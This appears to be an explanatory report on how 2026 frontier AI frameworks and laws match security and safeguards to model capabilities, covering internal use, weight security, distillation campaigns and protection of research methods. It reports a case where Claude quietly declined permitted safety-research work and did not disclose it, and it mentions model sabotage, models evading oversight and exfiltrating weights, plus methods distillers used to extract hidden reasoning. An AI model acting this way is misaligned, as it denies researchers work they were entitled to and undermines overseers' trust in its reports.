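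Anthropic recommends the strictest limits for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Developers of such models should be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees with maximum access couldn't use them to help cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require an internal usage policy with controls that even the chief executive and the engineers with the most access can't get around. The case must also cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than public products, and insiders who alter a model's weights.

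These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't promise to follow them unilaterally. Its own, less demanding plan is to collect records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This monitoring may catch a chief executive who misuses a model, but unlike a technical restriction, it doesn't necessarily stop the misuse.

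Anthropic has also started reviewing the risks of new models before its staff use them widely. It began with limited use of Model 2, a recent internal model it doesn't plan to release, in places with better controls. The review was much shorter than the review before a public launch and consisted mostly of discussions among senior people. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. thezvi argues that the main review may belong at this stage, since internal use could be the most dangerous use.

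### What stricter internal controls cost research

Internal controls take time and people away from other work. In April 2026, before the test incidents, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and reassigned some researchers from training models to safeguards and security. Its product teams paused most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to normal work by early summer.

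That same month, Anthropic stopped all changes to its main set of training tasks for about a month. It had been producing new tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of the same problem.

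These delays are substantial for a company racing its competitors, but some of the work probably improved the models as well as making them safer. A broken training task, for example, wastes computing power even if it teaches the model nothing dangerous. Anthropic hasn't published an overall estimate of the drawbacks or benefits, so it's hard to say how much the controls slowed its research.

Some safeguards can also interfere with safety research. Anthropic once asked Claude to invent new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned, so that researchers could study the result. Claude would only improve existing methods, and it didn't say so openly. The researchers found out three days later when they read its notes. Requiring every internal model to keep its full safeguards would cause more such problems and make it much harder to test dangerous capabilities accurately.

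Controls that restrict where a model can act, rather than what it may discuss, avoid much of this conflict. A researcher can study hacking in a sealed environment without losing much, provided the test doesn't need the internet. Blocking outgoing connections by default, which Anthropic now does on its computing clusters, mainly inconveniences people with a legitimate reason to connect. Monitoring takes little of researchers' time unless it produces many false alarms, but it reduces their privacy.

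The strictest controls are so expensive that competition affects whether a company adopts them. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace of development. It has therefore made some of its commitments conditional on competitors doing the same. But an employee or a model can cause harm inside a company whatever its competitors do. Many of the failures of 2026 also had relatively cheap remedies, such as checking that a classifier was running or that a test environment was really offline.

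## How frameworks match safeguards to capabilities

Companies write frontier frameworks partly to avoid having to choose safeguards during a launch. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, says that a main aim was to create "forcing functions". If a company has said it can't safely train a model with a certain ability until it has certain protections, it has a strong reason to build them quickly. This works only if a finding about the model leads to a definite requirement, and 2026 frameworks vary a lot in how definite their requirements are.

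### From a test result to a requirement at Google

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, is the clearest example of attaching a security level to each capability. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a particular path. This version added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm.

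Google tests a model on tasks drawn from specific threats. It tries to give the model suitable tools and computing power, because attackers may do the same. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, in case a model passes the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google investigates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying safeguards. But if Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead.

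Google commits to a full assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It reassesses later versions if their abilities have increased enough to undermine its earlier conclusions. This timing suits deployment mitigations, which protect the public service, better than weight security, because the weights exist for months before a release. Google says it applies safeguards throughout a model's life and, where appropriate, before the model reaches a threshold, but Google itself decides when that is appropriate.

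### The security level for each capability

Google uses RAND's security levels and adds one, "2+", between SL2 and SL3. The table gives Google's recommendations and the reasons for them.

| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
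| Help substantially with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but automated defences and social adaptation could limit the harm after a theft |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations | 2+ | The harm would develop slowly, and society could defend itself in other ways |
| Accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | SL3 | A thief could advance faster to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI |
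| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities, perhaps with no effective defence against them |

Level 2+ is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google's examples include checking training data for tampering, processing untrusted material in sandboxes, simulating attacks by skilled groups and responding to incidents around the clock. At SL3, Google would add measures to stop anyone from getting access alone. At SL4, it would also isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres.

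Google's recommendations are goals based on RAND's description of which attackers each level should stop. They don't include RAND's lists of measures, so an outsider can't check Google's compliance by going through a list. Level 2+ is particularly hard to assess because it addresses insiders and well-resourced criminals, whom SL3 is meant to stop, but doesn't commit Google to SL3.

Google's case for only moderate weight security on models with dangerous cyber capabilities depends on defenders moving quickly. If a model is stolen and defenders already have one as good, they can use it to find and fix flaws before the thief exploits them. A large software company might manage this, but a hospital with old equipment might not be able to install the fixes. The thief can start attacking as soon as the stolen copy runs, so Google's argument is much stronger for models that defenders have had for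 some time.

### Why deployment mitigations have no fixed levels

Google's 2024 framework had levels for deployment mitigations as well. Version 3.1 replaces them with a review process. Staff develop safeguards for the particular danger, test how robust they are, and estimate the remaining risk. A governance body then decides before release whether that risk is acceptable. After release, Google may revise the assessment if it learns of new incidents or weaknesses. A model at a tracked level needs only this risk assessment, while a model at a critical level also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

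Google says it chose this arrangement for flexibility, because deployment mitigations change often and depend on the capability. A classifier that recognises questions about pathogens can be quickly weakened by a new jailbreak, and it does not protect against manipulation. Safeguards might be enough for a private trial with a few testers but not for a public launch.

The drawback is that nobody outside Google can tell in advance what evidence would block a release. For example, the framework sets no minimum number of hours that a jailbreak should take and no maximum rate of harmful answers. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. A fixed level can also involve judgement, but it gives critics a stated target to compare with the result.

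### Why AI research calls for the strongest weight security

Google regards the ability to do AI research as a possible route to all the other dangerous capabilities, because a thief who stole a model with this ability could use it to build other models, including ones that are better at biology, hacking or manipulation. None of those models would have the original developer's safeguards.

Faster research makes the danger worse because it gives governments and companies less time to respond to each new capability. Anthropic illustrates this with a doubled rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, they would fit two years of progress into one and gain 81-fold. After two years the gain would be about 6,600-fold, compared with 81-fold at the normal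 rate.

A thief might gain much less than this. Someone who can't buy more chips would benefit only from the better methods, and running many copies of a stolen AI researcher would itself take a lot of chips. So Google's warning about automated research concerns actors with enough computing power, mainly states and large companies. These actors would benefit most from stealing such a model, and they are also the most able to defeat ordinary security. For biological weapons, Google assumes instead that the people who would benefit most from a model are poorly equipped to steal it.

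Deployment mitigations offer little help when the dangerous ability is AI research. The developer wants its own staff to use the model for this work, so it can't simply block the ability as it would block questions about nerve agents. On a public service, a classifier could not easily distinguish a hostile government's research from an ordinary company's. To deny the ability to a rival state, the developer mostly has to keep the weights secure.

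In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic said the threat from models that could do the work of a junior researcher generally came from AI systems sabotaging the company's work from inside, and did not depend on theft. This was one of its reasons for not requiring its security to stop sophisticated insiders. Concerns about sabotage and theft are compatible, because a model can be dangerous to its developer before it is worth much to a thief, and it becomes more valuable to thieves as it takes over more of the research. By 2026, Anthropic was recommending roughly SL4 security for models that could automate research or dramatically accelerate it.

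Google uses an unusual method to judge whether a model has reached its AI research thresholds: it looks at its own progress. For other dangers, attackers might put more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google's testers do, but Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up AI research. This is sensible, but the lower research threshold requires that a model *has been used* to accelerate progress. A model could therefore meet the definition only after it had been doing valuable work for some time, with its weights in use throughout.

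### Anthropic's plans and its recommendations

In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic still described its framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company had committed to pausing if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped this structure in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force from July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

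| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current classifiers, access controls and security | Show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous; guard against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | Withstand even well-resourced attackers, probably with security around SL4 |
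| Sabotage by misaligned models in high-stakes work | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, the monitoring and the remaining risk | Show that models won't commit sabotage that irreversibly makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating top-level research | Pursue ambitious security research, search records of AI development for threats, test the models' alignment and improve its own search for jailbreaks | Withstand even state-backed teams, probably with security around SL4, and prevent insiders from using the model to cause a catastrophe |

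Anthropic expects to meet its industry recommendations for known weapons. For new weapons, the gap between its plan and its recommendation is much larger. The recommendation names SL4, but in its plan the company promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, whose scope excludes many well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's example of who might use such a model is a threat actor with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities.

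The recommended security level also depends on who joins a credible industry-wide safety regime. Anthropic would set the level against the strongest plausible attackers outside the regime, so members would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This could greatly reduce costs if the most capable states joined. But a state could join and keep spying, so lowering security would be safe only if other members could verify that the state was using stolen or shared models responsibly.

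Anthropic dropped its detailed lists of controls in February and now asks developers to make a strong argument for safety instead. It recognises a weakness in this approach, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a strong argument. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must provide an argument and whether the argument is good enough.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

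Anthropic's research threshold, which has already been tested, can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, where automation has plausibly caused a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

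The second test has been hard to define. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. A company could therefore rely heavily on AI for research and remain below the threshold if some other obstacle cancelled out the AI's contribution.

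METR investigated the question at Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. The interval includes values well below and above 2, so these scores alone can't show whether the rate had doubled.

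People who examined the evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Anthropic's August Risk Report had put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had been crossed by the time the investigation came out.

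Five days after METR's findings, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the filing, which bases this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. There, Anthropic said the model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

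These statements are consistent, because the threshold can apply to the company's overall pace. But they make it harder to turn the finding into a security requirement, because weight security protects particular files. If no single model has reached the threshold, the policy doesn't specify which weights need the stronger protection. The obvious candidates are the company's most capable internal models, since The Indian Express reports that unreleased models were responsible for the acceleration METR described.

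The finding makes Anthropic's plans for this threshold more urgent, but it doesn't oblige the company to reach SL4 or stop training. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed one of these plans, an automated system for finding jailbreaks, on 6 October, almost three months early. The target was for the system to match or exceed everything that participants in the company's bug bounties could find against its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. The system is a deployment mitigation, so it doesn't stop a state from stealing the weights.

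Some of Anthropic's firmer commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the research threshold. If the company publishes a heavily redacted Risk Report about such a model, it must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. Under one reading of the November statements, Anthropic has met the threshold without having a highly capable model, so this duty might not apply yet. The company would do better to apply it anyway, because outsiders can't check a forecast about unreleased models.

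Outside review also has limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He promised a further report on where the company stands against its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

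### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main capability levels. A High capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and a Critical capability could open new ones. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, important systems without human help. A High model requires the security controls and release safeguards described earlier. The 2025 framework did not specify safeguards for a Critical model, but it required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified them.

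OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how this works in practice. After the preliminary evidence of August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, named Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group has access to the model's full capabilities.

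The framework led OpenAI to restrict its own use of Astra before release and delay valuable work. But a label such as Critical doesn't specify one of RAND's security levels, and OpenAI could move from a pause to a release within weeks because it judged for itself whether the new controls were sufficient.

AI self-improvement may become the harder case. OpenAI's 2025 framework required security controls for this category at the High level but no safeguards against public misuse, consistent with the view that possession of the weights matters most. It defined the Critical level as fully automated AI research. One measure is a model that helps produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This fivefold speedup is a much higher bar than Anthropic's doubling, so the same rate of progress could exceed Anthropic's threshold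 while remaining well below OpenAI's.

### Four other developers

Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI also published frameworks in 2025. The table compares what those versions required.

| Developer | Weight security | Deployment mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | At High risk, limits access to a core research team. At Critical, limits it to a few experts and adds protection against hacking and theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | Doesn't release a High-risk model until mitigations reduce the risk to moderate. Stops development at Critical |
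| Microsoft | At High risk, protects against most cybercrime groups and insiders. Reserves its strongest security for Critical | Applies safeguards suited to the risk, and pauses development and deployment if it can't mitigate the risk sufficiently |
| Amazon | Adds security measures when a model reaches a critical threshold, without naming a RAND level | Doesn't deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards |
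| xAI | Aims to stop theft by a motivated attacker who doesn't work for a state | Aims for the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests |

xAI's figure is the easiest to check, but it may not indicate much about safety. A model could refuse 19 simple requests out of 20 and still give in to every request that used a particular jailbreak. Microsoft's security goal is probably more useful, because it identifies the attackers that the security should stop, although an outsider would need access to Microsoft's systems to verify it.

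Meta's wording leaves the largest loophole. Meta promises protection against theft only as far as is commercially practicable, so it can argue that the promise excludes the most expensive measures, which are the ones most likely to be needed against attacks by states.

### Clauses about rivals

Google's framework contains a broader exception. Google may judge its security adequate even below the recommended level if it matches or exceeds that of other models "with similar capabilities or risk profiles." It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. When Google reviews the residual risk of misuse, it may consider whether an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards is already public.

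Google treats AI research slightly differently. Its list of factors for reviewing deployment mitigations at this threshold doesn't include rivals' models, perhaps because another company's careless use of its own model doesn't make Google's internal use safer. The exception for weight security applies even at the threshold where Google recommends SL4.

The reason for such clauses is that thieves can choose which developer to target. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen this year. The chance of at least one theft is about 67%. If one developer reduces its own chance to 2%, the overall chance falls only to about 60%. If all five do so, it falls to about 10%. Google therefore says that its security recommendations will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

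Anthropic similarly argues that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. In its July policy, Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to plan for.

One criticism is that a commitment with this exception may not bind anyone. A company facing a large security bill can point to a rival with weaker protection, and the rival can do the same. If both stay at SL2, each satisfies the test by matching the other. The frameworks then lose much of their original purpose, because a company can proceed without first building the protections.

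In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin questions what Anthropic stands for, partly because its 2026 policy gave up unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company couldn't provide assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with examples of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including its aggressive biology filters and its delay of Mythos. These examples show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss, but they don't restore a promise that outsiders could hold it to.

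The collective-action argument is fairly strong where several developers have equally dangerous models and the protection is very expensive. It is much weaker for the developer in the lead, because a thief couldn't get equally capable weights from a rival, so better security at that company directly reduces the danger. The argument also doesn't justify poor protection against a company's own models or staff. A model that escapes from one developer adds to the danger even if another developer's model could have escaped too.

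Anthropic's policy takes some account of this. It makes three commitments that depend on competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
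- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

All three require good information about competitors. Developers keep their best models and security arrangements private, and Anthropic admits it will often lack enough information to know whether a commitment applies. A company that wants to proceed can reasonably claim uncertainty in almost any situation. The commitments would mean more if outside inspectors could examine several developers and tell each roughly how its models and security compared with the others'.

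If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals' behaviour, its Risk Report must explain the comparison with rivals, the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to promote regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

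Google has no comparable duty to announce when it uses its exception. This is probably the easiest defect to fix. Disclosure wouldn't force Google to spend more on security, but it would show customers and governments when its security was no longer at the recommended level.

### What the law requires

GovAI notes that regulation in the European Union, California and New York built on companies' frameworks. These rules mostly require developers to have such a framework and follow it, and they don't assign a RAND level to each capability.

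The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signatories set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The code's measures for unreleased weights include encryption, tight limits on access and a register of every place where copies are stored.

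For deployment, signatories must use safeguards that withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. They must report within five days any serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a thief or the model itself exfiltrates the weights. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to it.

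The code has its own exception based on other developers' models, which exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. Stealing the exempt model would usually give a thief little that he couldn't download. This exception is narrower than Google's, because it compares a model's capabilities with what is already freely available rather than comparing one company's security with another's.

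The Act deals less directly with internal use. The code asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Act mainly concerns models placed on the EU market. Its preamble excludes models used only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. A model kept permanently for a developer's own research might therefore fall outside the rules.

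California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders, how it uses mitigations to address catastrophic risks, and how it manages risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight.

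Developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. However, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers may not have to report a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone, even though that is when a warning would be most useful.

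SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less in the document the law covers. Anthropic has a compliance framework for such laws, and says it will handle legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents. Calvin argues that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, the company's most detailed statements about internal risk are in the policy, which the state is less able to enforce.

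New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In its final form it largely follows California's SB 53, so it also relies on large developers to write and publish a framework that covers weight security, mitigations and internal use. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tiny fraction of what it would cost a frontier developer to move from SL3 to SL4.

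## Ways a capability spreads without theft of the weights

A developer could meet every security requirement in these frameworks and laws and still see its model's abilities appear elsewhere. A rival can buy access to the model and train its own model on the answers. The rival can also learn the research methods behind the model, for example from a former employee. Or it can find similar methods itself, train a comparable model and publish the weights.

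### Learning from a served model's answers

In distillation, a company sends many requests to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to give the same answers. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

A student model learns more from answers that include the reasoning, so distillers try to collect the teacher model's reasoning as well as its conclusions. They can also ask the teacher to write practice tasks, or to grade the student's attempts so that they can train the student towards the highest-graded ones.

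In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. They generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had named seven companies. The table shows the five for which it gave totals.

| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 |
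|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February figure, though some of the increase may be due to better detection. The other two companies collected data less directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors who had logged other people's conversations with Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

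Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls against China, so it has an interest in accusing them. But the NSA, CISA and FBI make similar claims in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy and say it has made their development significantly faster and cheaper. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. According to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials complained in July.

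The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a student model learned from them. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it hasn't published the results.

### How a distilled model differs from a stolen copy

Weight security can't prevent distillation, because the distiller uses answers that the server is supposed to send. An egress limit low enough to stop distillation would stop ordinary customers too, and a check for hidden data would find nothing wrong. The developer has to use classifiers, logs and identity checks to work out who is asking and what they are doing with the answers.

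Distillation copies only the abilities that the distiller's requests bring out, while stealing the weights gives the thief the whole model at once, including abilities nobody has thought to ask about. The distiller also needs chips, engineers and a model to train. Reuters concluded in its investigation that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

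The developer can also interrupt a distillation campaign, and the distiller has to start collecting responses again when a better model comes out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Withholding a model from the public is a fairly good defence against distillation, although it doesn't prevent theft of the weights. As of September, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the public. The defence fails if someone obtains a key, as the contractors who gained access to Mythos Preview did in April.

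A distilled model can be as unprotected as a stolen one. The student doesn't come with the teacher's classifiers, and its owner can leave refusals out of the training data. Anthropic reports that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges it trains on contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If this is right, a classifier that blocks dangerous questions won't keep these abilities from spreading, because a student can gain them from answers to harmless questions.

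### Defences against distillation

A single request from a distiller usually looks harmless. It may ask for a careful data analysis, as thousands of customers do. Distillation becomes apparent from a pattern of requests, such as near-identical ones from hundreds of accounts that share payment methods. Anthropic therefore looks for networks of accounts and tries to trace each network to a company, so that it can ban the accounts together.

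The busiest campaigns are easier to spot. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 850 per account. Moonshot's traffic was much less conspicuous. Over ten days it passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day. The requests would also have looked like normal use, because they came from real people who thought they were using Moonshot's model.

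Bans are slow to stop a distiller who has accounts in reserve. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool. Bans also can't recover transcripts that a distiller has already saved or bought.

Anthropic's other approach is to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning rather than the full text, so a student model sees fewer of the steps, though honest customers lose that detail too. Distillers have found ways around this. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the full reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Moonshot and DeepSeek found another weakness that let them recover the hidden reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation,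 a common step in such attacks.

According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation*, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. It often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the distillation it detects, so a campaign that evaded detection would also look like a reduction. A campaign of Alibaba's size would still collect about 15 million exchanges after a 90% cut, nearly as many as the three companies in the February disclosure collected together, and 1.5 million after a 99% cut.

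Some distillers switch to another model when safeguards get in their way. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills. Fable's cyber safeguards interfered so much that Zhipu switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another US company's best model, which Zhipu's staff considered less well protected. IBTimes UK also describes reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. Those reports rest mostly on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for them. OpenAI has separately disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The campaign involved more than 15,000 users, and OpenAI linked a core group of them to Moonshot.

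One company's defences may therefore protect that company's advantage without doing much to slow the spread of the capability. Developers can reduce this problem by sharing information about distillers' accounts, as Anthropic says it does.

### Why research methods are harder to guard than weights

A rival that learns how a developer trains its models may not need the models' weights or answers. This knowledge, which RAND calls "algorithmic insights", includes model designs, ways of selecting training data, techniques for improving a finished model and methods for running it efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

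Stolen weights provide one model that is useful immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model its new owner builds. RAND gives the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that learned this technique before it was public would not have gained a model to run, but could have made each of its later models much more useful. It would still have needed chips, data and good engineers, so stolen methods mainly help states and large companies.

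Weights are large and slow to copy out, which gives a defender time, but a research method can leak almost instantly. A two-page description of a new method might be 5 kilobytes, about 400 million times smaller than the 2 TB model in the earlier examples. Under an egress limit of 1 MB per second, it could be sent out in five milliseconds. Someone could also remember the method and pass it on. Experts told RAND that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or party conversation.

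Methods also exist in more places than weights do. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers, but its researchers need to discuss their methods, write them down and turn them into code. Some methods are visible from outside. For example, just by using a company's model, rivals could tell that it reasoned before answering.

RAND's July 2026 report lists 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain research methods, in the same nine categories as its routes to the weights. Six of them are specific to research methods:

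- getting information out of staff in conversation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later reveals what it knows

The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. RAND also warns about a company's own AI tools. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may reveal a secret project to an employee who isn't supposed to know about it.

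### Five levels of protection for research methods

RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same five grades of attacker as its levels for weights. Each level adds to the protection a company already needs for its weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The main idea is to compartmentalize research so that people see only the parts they need.

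| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Attack-detection software on important devices | Minimal |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices for AI research, monitoring for unusual staff behaviour | Noticeable loss of flexibility |
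| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments, shielded rooms, rules on foreign travel, reporting of personal relationships | Likely to change how the whole company operates |
| ISL5 | No remote work, living quarters on site, nobody with access to two of the most secret compartments | Security takes priority even during a serious breakdown |

The last restriction is especially harmful to research because AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. RAND expects the conflict between security and productivity at the top levels to be sharper for research methods than for weights. A company can secure a weights file without changing most people's jobs, but to limit what employees know, it has to limit whom they talk to.

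RAND based the levels on the judgement of 20 experts, consulted mainly through a workshop in May 2025. The experts largely agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 and about the danger from insiders. They disagreed about measures such as soundproofing, which people from intelligence agencies mostly considered essential and some cybersecurity specialists thought unnecessary or too expensive. The framework is therefore a reasonable starting point, but there is little evidence that a company at ISL4 would keep its methods from a foreign intelligence agency.

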